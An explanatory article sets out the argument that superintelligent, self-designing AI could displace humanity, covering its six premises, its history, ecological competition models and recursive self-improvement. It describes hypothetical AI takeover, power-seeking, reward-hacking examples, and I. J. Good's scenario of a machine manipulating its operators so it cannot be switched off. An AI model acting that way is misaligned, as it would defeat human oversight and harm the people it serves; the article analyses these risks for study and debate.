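# Would a Superintelligence Be Humanity's Rival? The Argument That Self-Designing Machines Could Displace People

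## The argument and its premises

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of machine that would far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Designing machines is one such task, so a superintelligence could presumably design better machines than people can, including its own replacements. Since the 1860s, various writers have feared that these later machines would pursue ends that leave too little room for people, and that people would lose the resulting competition for energy, materials and control. This outcome is called displacement. Its most publicized form is extinction, but it can also happen more slowly. People could lose the resources or influence they need to continue because machines attacked them, because prices rose beyond their reach, or because they handed over one decision after another until none were left.

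### The basic terms

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence would be far more capable, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. A chess program that beats every living player meets neither definition, because it can do only one thing.

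An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The chess program is an agent in this thin sense because it picks moves that lead towards checkmate, while a pocket calculator is not. Whether a superintelligence would have to be an agent is disputed. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a philosophical survey of the arguments for catastrophe, describes two positions. Joe Carlsmith holds that developers will build goal-directed systems on purpose because they are so useful for complicated work, or that training on such work will produce goal pursuit without anyone intending it. Eric Drexler answers that very advanced systems without goals of this kind are both possible and preferable.

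A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose final goal is to prove theorems. Such a system would find money useful only because it can pay for things like research assistants and computers. Money would help with many other final goals too, and the claim that very different agents would find the same means useful is called instrumental convergence.

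A system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers meant it to have. The difference can be small or large, and it can arise even when developers are careful. In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, developers let a system try a task, score the result, and adjust the system to score better next time, rather than writing down how to do the task. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. The first is that developers choose a bad score. In a boat-racing video game, a system rewarded for collecting points learned to circle and pick up points instead of winning the race. The second can happen even with a good score. Researchers trained a system to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and it learned to collect shields, which helped. It kept collecting shields when it was moved to a world without monsters. Both games were harmless, but each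 system had become competent at something its makers had not asked for.

A successor is an AI system that an earlier one designed entirely or mostly on its own. Today's models are at most a borderline case. AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues say is arguably an early stage of AI building better AI. But people still decide what to build and what to train it for.

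### The six premises

There is no official version of the argument. The critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that they have no standard text to answer. They settle on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, as the nearest thing to one. Spelled out, the case for displacement by self-designing machines needs six premises:

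1. People build superintelligent agents.
2. Those agents design their successors, and people lose their say over what the successors want.
3. The successors' goals give people too little weight.
4. What the successors want competes with what people need, or people stand in their way.
5. Displacing people serves the successors better than trading with them or leaving them alone.
6. The successors are able to do it.

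If all six hold, people lose what they need to continue.

The word "agents" matters in premise 1. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book for The Argument, Kelsey Piper identifies three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares defend at length: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. Piper finds that they also rely on two premises they barely defend: that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense, and that nobody can build a superintelligence in the near term without giving it the power to form and pursue long-term goals. Piper thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is over the second of these, because many people who dismiss the danger are picturing a much better chatbot that answers questions superbly but has no goals of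 its own.

Bales and colleagues offer several reasons why someone might build a dangerous agent. Some developers may not believe in the danger. Companies and governments compete, and competition rewards speed over care. A system might also behave well throughout development and turn dangerous only in use, in which case its makers would find out too late.

Premise 4 is true if either of two claims is true. The first is that machines and people might need the same energy or land. The second is that people might be an obstacle to the machines, because people can switch them off, pass laws against them, or build a competing system with different goals.

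Premise 5 is easy to overlook. Bales and colleagues organise their survey around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could be catastrophic, and why people would deploy such systems anyway. None of the four separately addresses whether taking from people would benefit an AI more than dealing with them. Rich and powerful parties compete with weaker ones all the time and still find it cheaper to buy what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people are unlikely to be of much use to a superintelligence. That is a claim about whether dealing with people would be worthwhile, and it could be false even if everything else in the argument were true.

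Piper thinks the book is strongest on premise 6. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a modern military with an army of the 1800s. Piper prefers to compare parents with five-year-olds, whose plots fail because they cannot tell which clues will give them away, such as superglue on their hands. This comparison works for an adversary with a very large advantage in planning and general knowledge, but it gives little guidance about a system that is superhuman at mathematics and mediocre at logistics.

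### Neither hatred nor consciousness

None of the six premises mentions malice. Piper's review lists some ways a powerful system could kill everyone as a side effect: using the oxygen in the atmosphere for something else, running operations that give off a great deal of waste heat, or making sure that nobody builds another AI. Soares made the same point in an August 2026 interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* ("If I'm right, there will be no survivors"). He said that a far more capable AI could eliminate people without hating them, just by competing with them for the same resources, and that people would lose that competition.

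The argument also does not require the machines to feel anything. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) observe that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences. They give the example of chess programs, which steer games towards the positions they favour but, as far as anyone can tell, are not conscious. Saying that such a system "wants" to win means that it reliably selects moves that lead to winning, and changes them when its opponent gets in the way. Bales and colleagues also set aside consciousness, personhood and humanlike beliefs. They would even replace the word "intelligence" with "supercapability", meaning great skill at whatever tasks are useful for gaining power.

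Whether the machines are conscious affects how bad the outcome would be. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1970 that a society of unconscious machines might carry on in complex and interesting ways after people had died out, but that it would all be pointless because no one would be there to be interested. Luke Muehlhauser reproduces the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012).

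### What remains if a premise fails

The argument does not need every premise as stated, because several have substitutes. If AI systems never learn to redesign themselves, as premise 2 assumes they will, human engineers could still improve them a little each year. Watson's *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, a Swiss summary of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, makes clear that their thesis does not depend on a sudden burst of self-improvement. It requires only that systems improve step by step until they overtake people in all areas. With self-design, however, each generation puts another designer between human intentions and the system that acts.

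Premise 1 has a partial substitute as well. Software is easy to copy, so a very large population of merely capable systems could gain collective power by cooperating, a possibility Bales and colleagues call supernumerosity. Consent is the substitute for premise 6. People might give power to systems that could never seize it, because the systems do useful work and people prefer the results. Bales and colleagues mention militaries handing control of drones to AI. If premise 5 fails because systems gain more from trade than from theft, people are safe from attack but could still have little left to sell.

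The argument depends most on Premise 3. A superintelligence that gave people enough weight would leave them room even if it were fully capable of displacing them and had strong competing uses for the Earth's surface. The remaining danger would come mostly from people using such systems against one another. So if developers could reliably give their systems the goals they intend, and those goals persisted from one successor to the next, most of the argument would fail.

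Someone who gives each of the six premises a 90 percent probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the full chain a probability of about 53 percent. At 80 percent for each premise the result is 26 percent, and at 70 percent it is 12 percent. Two people who differ modestly on each premise can therefore disagree widely about the full chain. These figures leave out the substitute routes, so they understate the total risk for anyone who takes those routes seriously. They also depend on how finely the argument is divided, since a critic can always make a conclusion look unlikely by splitting the argument into more steps.

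### From Butler to Joy

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published the first well-known version of the argument four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch in June 1863, Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than animals. He asked what sort of creature would succeed humanity as master of the Earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler's machines have no evil passions such as jealousy or avarice, and they treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs. They can safely be kind, and they have to be, because they need people to feed them, repair them and deliver their young.

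Butler saw that this protection would last only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, and he noted that people had every interest in helping them do so. Machines were already making machines in 1863, though "the days of flirtation, courtship, and matrimony" seemed remote. In terms of the six premises, Butler thought premise 5 false for as long as machines could not produce their own successors. He then abruptly demanded the immediate destruction of every machine, adding that if this had become impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how much of this was a joke, but the dependence argument is serious.

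Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science, cited Butler by name in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for a BBC radio programme. Turing imagined a schoolmaster educating a machine with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, similar to the reward signal in modern reinforcement learning. He thought such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler returned to the subject. Turing gave reasons why machines would become more capable than people, but no reason why they would want control.

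Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the step about self-design. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay usually dated to 1965, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would result, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good opens the essay by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before 2000.

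Good's other writings come closer to the modern worry. In 1959, according to lukeprog's timeline, Good wrote that the explosion could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to make the machines aim to serve human beings. By 1970 Good was disputing the idea that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, pick older men who would not mind losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. Good concluded that people had to watch the machines' motivation, as they do with politicians.

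These ideas stayed mostly among specialists and science fiction readers until April 2000, when *Wired* magazine ran an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) described a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil that had made intelligent robots seem a near prospect. Joy expected computers to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day by 2030, and thought it only a small step from an intelligent robot to a robot species, able to make "evolved copies of itself". Much of the essay's force came from two passages by other writers. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that robot industries could make the necessities of life too expensive for people to survive. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, described people becoming so dependent on machines that turning them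 off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called him criminally insane but found his reasoning hard to dismiss.

### Who presses the argument now, and who rejects it

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the most extreme position among the argument's prominent defenders. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (September 2026), Soares says that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies. Business Today reported in *'AI could end humanity in...'* that Soares, asked the next month whether humans might be gone within ten years, put the chance that "we don't have a decade" at more than 50 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, is much less certain. International Business Times, in *Five Leading AI Experts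 Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), quotes Hinton telling the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", and that nobody knows how to estimate it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a more technical case in *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that the danger comes from machines that pursue fixed objectives their makers specified imperfectly.

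Sceptics dispute different premises. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, doubts premise 6. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. In this reconstruction, LeCun argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no single actor keeps a decisive lead, and that countermeasures have followed every past technology. He also expects that each person will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them, which will work like a spam filter. That defence assumes that the assistants are on their owners' side, so it depends on premise 3 being false for most systems.

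The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the concept of superintelligence. In an open letter in autumn 2026, which Scott Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to machines. He says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, a blogger who takes the danger seriously, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that a later model will at some point be more intelligent than people in the same ordinary sense. This reply answers the objection about a single scale, but it answers the point about experiments less well, because people have more time to notice what a system is doing if it must wait for laboratories and factories.

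The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025). Rendall and colleagues think humanity could lose its future in a race to superintelligence, but they name this paper as one of perhaps the two strongest pieces on the other side. If Thorstad is right, premise 2 can't rely on an intelligence explosion, though slow improvement would remain possible.

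Koçak and colleagues found that the two camps differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, rather than in their values. The researchers used language models to extract 209 conclusions about existential risk from Fridman's interviews, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and the rest neutral. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who considers superintelligence permanently uncontrollable, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what present systems can do. They disagree about how fast capabilities will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

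## What makes two parties rivals

Premise 4 is, in effect, that machines and people would be rivals. Two parties are rivals when at least one of them does worse if the other gets more of what it wants, because they use the same resources or because they can block each other. Rivalry can be one-sided. A city that pumps a lake dry for drinking water is a rival to the fish, even though the fish do the city no harm.

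### Competition, blocking, side effects and hostility

Two farms that irrigate from the same small river compete for its water, because neither can use what the other pumps out. They compete even if their owners like each other and agree about everything.

One party can block another even when they don't compete for a resource. Suppose someone wants to build a tower and a neighbour can refuse permission. The refusal uses up nothing, but the builder would be better off if the neighbour lost the right to refuse. Similarly, people could block a machine that had all the energy it could use, because they might still switch it off.

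A side effect is a harm that gives nobody an advantage. If a power station warms the river and kills the fish that a village eats, the station's owners gain nothing from the dead fish, and a cooling pond would solve the problem at some cost. If the villagers go to court, they become the owners' rivals, because they can then block the station. Side effects are hard to tell from competition when both sides use what is damaged, such as clean air.

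Hostility means wanting another party to lose for its own sake. Two bakeries can compete for decades without hostility, and a person can hate a film star without affecting the star. More water would end the farms' conflict, and a binding promise might satisfy the builder, but neither would help against a party whose final goal was to ruin the other.

"Doing worse" also needs a point of comparison. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes what each party would have if the other did not exist from what each would have if the two failed to reach an agreement. In the model, people without AI have a payoff of about 0.63 out of a maximum of 1. If a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with half of that, they would do better to accept a peaceful agreement worth 0.4, even though it leaves them more than a third worse off than if the machines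 had never existed.

Mohseni calls a relationship mutualistic when both parties do better than they would without each other. Such parties can still be rivals. If machines made every resource four times as productive in human hands, people in this model would need only a quarter of all resources to live as well as before. With half of them, people would be better off than before, but they would still lose something whenever more resources went to the machines.

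### When compatible aims collide

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could get what they want if everything were a red cube, but they are probably at odds if either project might fail for lack of energy.

Suppose one person wants to paint 100 objects red, another wants to cut them all into cubes, and each job takes one unit of energy per object. Both get everything they want if they have 200 units, but with only 150, 50 jobs go undone and each unit used for painting leaves one more object uncut. The two people now conflict, although their wishes haven't changed. The conflict would also disappear if the painter were content with 50 red objects, so it requires both a shortage and at least one party that keeps wanting more.

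### Competitive exclusion

Ecologists have studied competition between species more precisely than anyone has studied competition between people and machines. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out the mathematics, and the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause, in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), tested it on single-celled animals. Gause put 20 *Paramecium caudatum* and 20 of the smaller *Paramecium aurelia* together in small tubes of salt solution. Every day he added fresh bacteria, their only food, and removed a tenth of the population to count it. Each species did well alone. When they were together, both grew for about a week, until they were eating all the available food. *P. caudatum* then dwindled as *P. aurelia* took over its share, and in further experiments one species always completely displaced the other. A paper on *gauseR*, software for refitting his data, credits these tests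 with laying the groundwork for a century of experiments.

The equations for two competing species are:

dN₁/dt = b₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − αN₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = b₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − βN₁) / K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, t is time, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which they grow. b is the rate at which each member would multiply if nothing held it back. K is the largest population the environment can support when the species lives alone. One member of species 2 takes up α places for species 1, and one member of species 1 takes up β places for species 2. The fraction at the end of each line is the share of places still vacant.

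The coefficients can be very unequal. In one of Gause's cultures, each member of a larger species, *Stylonychia mytilus*, took up the places of 5.5 *P. caudatum*, while each *P. caudatum* took up only 0.12 of a *Stylonychia* place. When Gause used a richer medium with wild bacteria, the imbalance reversed. A coefficient can also be negative, which means that one species helps the other. *In vitro competition between two transmissible cancers*, which fits the same equations to tumour cells from Tasmanian devils, classifies two positive coefficients as competition, two negative ones as mutualism, and one of each as parasitism. In one of Gause's experiments, *P. aurelia* helped *P. caudatum* to grow for the first few days and began to harm it as the food ran down, the same change that Grace's painter and cutter go through.

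Side effects count too, because α measures lost places regardless of the cause. Gause also grew two yeasts that stopped multiplying when the alcohol they produced became too strong, before they had used up their food. Without air, the first yeast held the second back about three times as strongly as the second held itself back. With some air, the first yeast made less alcohol, and the ratio fell to 1.25.

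*Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* describes a simple test for whether two species can coexist stably: each must be able to increase when it is rare and the other is at full strength. At its full number, K₂, species 2 takes up αK₂ places, so species 1 can increase only if αK₂ is less than K₁. In the same way, species 2 can increase only if βK₁ is less than K₂. If only one condition holds, the species that can increase when rare displaces the other. If neither holds, the winner depends on the starting numbers.

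The growth rates b do not appear in these conditions, so fast growth brings a species to its limit sooner but does not by itself decide which species survives. Growth rates mattered in Gause's tubes because of the daily sampling. In one series, the food could support 105 units (by volume) of *P. aurelia* or 64 of *P. caudatum*, so a unit of *P. caudatum* ate about 1.64 times as much. Under the conditions above, those figures alone leave the two species exactly balanced. But Gause removed a tenth of both every day, and *P. aurelia*, which had a growth rate of 1.12 a day against 0.79, replaced its losses faster. Machines that could rebuild faster than people after every storm or war would have the same advantage.

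### Ten units of people or a thousand of machines

Suppose an environment can support 10 units of people or 1,000 units of machines. In the first equation, K₁ is 10 and K₂ is 1,000, so people can recover from small numbers only if 1,000 × α is less than 10, which means α must be less than 0.01. Each machine unit must therefore take less than 1 percent of what a human unit takes from the resource that limits people.

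Suppose cropland is the limiting resource, there are 1,000 fields, and each unit of people needs 100 of them. If the environment can support 1,000 units of machines and each occupies one field, they will fill every field. If each occupies half a field, they will take 500 and leave enough for 5 units of people, assuming people do not crowd the machines in return. This is true whether or not the machines are clever or have any use for crops. The more machines the environment can support, the less land each can occupy without displacing people entirely. If it could support 10,000 units, each would have to occupy less than a tenth of a field, or 0.1 percent of what a unit of people needs.

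The 1 percent rule does not account for people already being established. If each human unit could close off the places of more than 100 machine units, for instance by refusing permits for data centres, then 10 human units would close off all 1,000 places and the machines could never get started. People would survive by blocking the machines, even though the machines could have crowded people out once they were numerous.

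The equations leave out dependence. *P. aurelia* did not need *P. caudatum* to maintain its test tube, while today's machines need people to make chips and run power stations. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models two populations that affect each other's growth. In the model, machines that cannot recover from failures on their own cannot drive the human population to zero, because human decline weakens the machines as well. Machine activity in the model can also help or harm people. If harmful activity does three times as much damage per unit as helpful activity does good, more than three quarters of machine activity has to be helpful for people to gain on balance. On this view, whether machines crowd people out depends on what the machines do as well as on how many there are.

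### Separate niches

Species that need some of the same things often live side by side for a very long time. The usual explanation is that they occupy different niches, meaning different combinations of food, place and conditions. Gause's *P. caudatum* died out beside *P. aurelia* but survived beside a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*. Macmillan's textbook account *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources* explains that *P. bursaria* ate yeast rather than bacteria.

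The best-known example in the wild is the five species of warbler that hunt insects in the same spruce forests of the north-eastern United States, which the ecologist Robert MacArthur described in 1958. They seemed to break the rule of competitive exclusion, but MacArthur found that each species fed mostly in its own part of the tree and in its own way. Three years later G. Evelyn Hutchinson raised a harder case, the paradox of the plankton, in which dozens of species share a handful of nutrients in the same well-mixed water. Part of Hutchinson's answer was that conditions in a lake change before any one species can displace the others.

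The more unequal two competitors are, the more their niches must differ for both to survive. *A native annual forb locally excludes a closely related introduced species*, a study of two small flowering plants, uses the condition ρ < κ < 1/ρ for coexistence. Here ρ is niche overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and κ is the ratio of the two species' competitive strength. At an overlap of 0.5, both plants can persist if the stronger is less than twice as strong as the other. If it is a hundred times as strong, the overlap must be below 0.01. Small populations are also vulnerable to chance. *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion* (Badali and Zilman, 2020) examines how random fluctuations can eliminate one of two species even where the equations predict that both will last.

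People and machines may well have different niches, since they need different resources, such as food for people and silicon for machines. Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, compares the boundary between these niches to a treeline, above which grass survives because trees cannot grow there. Solar-powered machines would prefer deserts and eventually orbit. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the Earth's ice-free land is bad for solar panels but decent for people.

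The comparison has a weakness that Bardi partly concedes. Trees cannot grow above the treeline, but machines could put panels on cloudy land and get less power from them, so people would be relying on the machines having better options elsewhere. Niches are also much less fixed for machines than for warblers, because an engineer, or a machine doing an engineer's work, can redesign a power supply. Hutchinson's lakes are even less reassuring, because coexistence there depends on constant disturbance, which a capable planner might be able to prevent.

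### Gorillas

Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy among much more intelligent machines. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise, by accident, to the human lineage, and the gorillas' future now depends largely on what people do.

Competition for food explains little of the gorillas' decline. People hunt them for meat and clear their forests for farms, timber and mines, and Ebola has killed thousands. Clearing forests is competition for land, but hunters want the gorillas themselves. People have also reversed the decline in some places. In the Virunga volcanoes of central Africa, the number of mountain gorillas rose from about 250 in the early 1980s to about 600 in 2016, after governments and conservation groups paid for guards and veterinary care. The gap in intelligence hadn't changed, but people had started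 to want the gorillas to survive. This supports the importance of premise 3, that the stronger party's goals give the weaker one too little weight.

The comparison with gorillas fails when it comes to how designed machines originate. Gorillas had no control over how humans came to exist, whereas developers have some power to choose what their machines will want, test them for dangerous habits, and decide not to build them, although their methods are unreliable.

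### The second species argument

Richard Ngo gives a more general version of the argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He argues that people control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate large societies and use advanced technology. If AI systems become better at both and pursue large-scale goals that conflict with people's, humanity could become the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

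People can clearly eliminate other animals. The moa, giant flightless birds of New Zealand, disappeared within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival, mainly because people hunted them. It is less clear whether intelligence itself explains such cases. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* lists the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense. In terms of the equations, an elephant takes up almost none of a moth's places, so its intelligence gives it little reason or opportunity to displace moths.

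Grace doubts that individual intelligence explains human power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because of knowledge and institutions that many people built over time. An AI system slightly smarter than one person would therefore not automatically match a whole society. But Grace also guesses that AI systems would absorb humanity's stored knowledge and coordinate better than people do, so the outcome might not change much even if individual intelligence doesn't explain human power.

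The word "species" is also misleading because members of a species inherit similar bodies and drives. Lo and Zhao note that in AI systems, design determines how faithfully behaviour passes to the next generation. Two systems from different developers could have less in common with each other than either has with its owners, and some systems might help people against others. The second species argument therefore also depends on the assumption that systems with goals opposed to people's would be strong enough, separately or together, to outweigh any systems on the human side.

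### Neanderthals

Neanderthals look like a closer match, because they were intelligent, made tools and hunted many of the same animals as modern humans. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, thousands of years after modern humans reached Europe. Bardi attributes their disappearance to overlapping niches but gives no evidence. The timing and the shared prey fit that explanation, but nobody has confirmed it.

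Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, and their DNA shows inbreeding. In a 2019 simulation, Krist Vaesen and colleagues found that populations this small could have died out through inbreeding and bad luck, without competition from modern humans. Some Neanderthals were also absorbed through interbreeding, and most people whose ancestry lies outside Africa carry roughly 2 percent Neanderthal DNA. Machines cannot absorb people this way. If chance and small numbers were the main causes of the extinction, it is weak evidence about what would happen to eight billion people who meet a cleverer competitor. If competition was the main cause, the precedent is worrying, because the two kinds of human were so similar that a modest advantage must have been enough.

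### South America after the land bridge

South America was an island continent for most of the last 60 million years and had its own hoofed mammals, giant sloths and pouched predators. The land bridge at Panama was complete by about 3 million years ago, and animals crossed in both directions. Today roughly half of South America's kinds of mammals descend from northern immigrants, including its cats, dogs, deer and llamas. A much smaller share of North America's mammals came from the south. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson popularized the explanation that repeated contact with Asian species had made northern mammals better competitors.

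Later fossil work has weakened that story. The large pouched predators were already declining before the big northern cats and dogs arrived. *Thylacosmilus*, a sabre-toothed southern predator, died out before sabre-toothed cats reached its range, so the cats cannot have displaced it. A 2020 analysis by Juan Carrillo and colleagues traced much of the imbalance to high extinction among southern mammals, which left fewer of them to move north. The data do not show how far competition, new predators or a cooling climate caused those extinctions. Some southern giants, such as the rhinoceros-sized *Toxodon*, lived alongside the newcomers for more than 2 million years and died out only near the end of the last ice age, when people arrived and the climate changed.

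The northern mammals evolved separately from the southern ones before the two groups met. AI systems, by contrast, are developed within human society, trained on human writing and dependent for now on human industry, so people have a chance to influence them before any contest begins. However, the speed of change favours the machines. Mammals on both sides of the land bridge evolved over thousands of generations. Lo and Zhao put one cycle of AI training and deployment at between three months and a year, which allows 25 to 120 generations of AI systems within one human generation.

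## Machines that design their successors

AI generations are short, but for now people decide most of what changes from one to the next. Premise 2 is that machines will take over those decisions. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Good's "intelligence explosion" is the extreme case, in which each round comes faster than the last. Many versions of the argument also rely on recursive self-improvement to support premise 6, the successors' ability to displace people, by explaining how machines would get so far ahead.

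### How one design could speed up the next

An AI system can help build a better one by writing software, finding faster ways to train models, producing training data or designing chips. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which the computer scientist Jeff Clune and a team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI published in 2025, modifies its own code. According to Today Headline's *AI that can modify and improve its own code is here*, the system reads the logs of its performance on a programming test, proposes one change, makes it and takes the test again. It keeps every working version in an archive, even those that score worse than the versions they came from, because a poor design sometimes leads to a good one. Over 80 generations, its score on SWE-bench, a common programming test, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The underlying language model stayed the same, so all of the gain came from using it better.

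Gains like these could compound. Suppose that each generation does research twice as fast as its predecessor, and that the first takes 12 months to design its successor. If each new design needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second step takes 9 months, the third takes 6.75, and so on. The total stays below 48 months however many steps there are, so on paper capability rises without limit within four years. If each new design instead needs three times as much research, the steps take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though every generation is better than the last.

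Whether an intelligence explosion occurs depends on how much faster each generation works compared with how much harder the next improvement is to find.

### Diminishing returns

Thorstad, a philosopher who argues against the singularity hypothesis, expects the difficulty of improving machines to grow too fast for progress to keep accelerating, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s the industry needed about 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace as it did at the start. Thorstad also thinks that accelerating growth rarely lasts long in any field, so those who predict it carry the burden of proof.

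The chip figures are less discouraging than they look. An 18-fold increase over about 20 doublings means that each doubling took roughly 15 percent more research than the one before. If each doubling also doubled the speed of research, the gain in speed would outweigh the extra research by more than enough for an explosion.

But, as Thorstad also points out, doubling a machine's computing power does not make it twice as good at research. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear improvement. How much this matters depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by 10, so a linear rise in points is an exponential rise in those odds. There is no agreed scale for research ability, so it is hard to say what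 these examples imply for a machine that designs machines.

AI also changes the supply of researchers. Chipmakers had to find and train people over decades. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Even if ideas get harder to find, a developer with enough computing power can use far more AI agents to look for them.

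### Physical bottlenecks

Speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the job that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that share gets. If AI takes over 90 percent of the work in developing a model and does it 10 times as fast, the whole job goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the other 10 percent would limit the speed-up to 10 times.

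Google has run into this limit. Its AlphaEvolve system, which searches for better algorithms, made one component of the training process for the Gemini models 23 percent faster. But Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that total training time fell by only about 1 percent. This implies that the component took up around 5 percent of the time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes a similar problem, in which human review of code became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the company's code.

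The philosopher Magnus Vinding takes the objection further in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016). He argues that the ability to build better computers belongs to a whole economy rather than a single mind. Even a system that outthinks every engineer would need mines, power stations, lithography machines and thousands of specialised firms. Vinding adds that civilization has been using its tools to make better tools for centuries, yet the growth rate of the world economy peaked in the 1960s. One reply is that population growth peaked at about the same time. If economic growth slowed because the supply of new researchers slowed, machines that can copy themselves would remove that constraint.

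Bottlenecks of this kind weaken premise 6 more than premise 2. A system can redesign software at the speed of its computers, but it can't build a power station that fast. Favaro and Clark concede the same about the benefits of AI. Even a more intelligent system would have to wait decades to find out what a drug does over decades of use. People would have years to notice a system that had to build its own factories before it could do without them. They would have less time if the system could use what already exists, by breaking into computers or persuading people to act for it.

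Premise 6 does not depend on an intelligence explosion, since machines that improved steadily would also surpass people eventually. But slow progress makes it more likely that several developers will remain at similar levels of capability, and some of their systems might then help people restrain others.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic began publishing figures on AI's role in building AI in September 2026, with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Leading is AL4, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level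 prompt while a person supervises. AI collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work in August, but did none of it with full autonomy.

To get these numbers, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Claude is not an impartial judge of itself, so the exact figure deserves little trust. But a consistent bias in Claude's favor would also have inflated February's figure, so such bias alone does not explain the steep rise.

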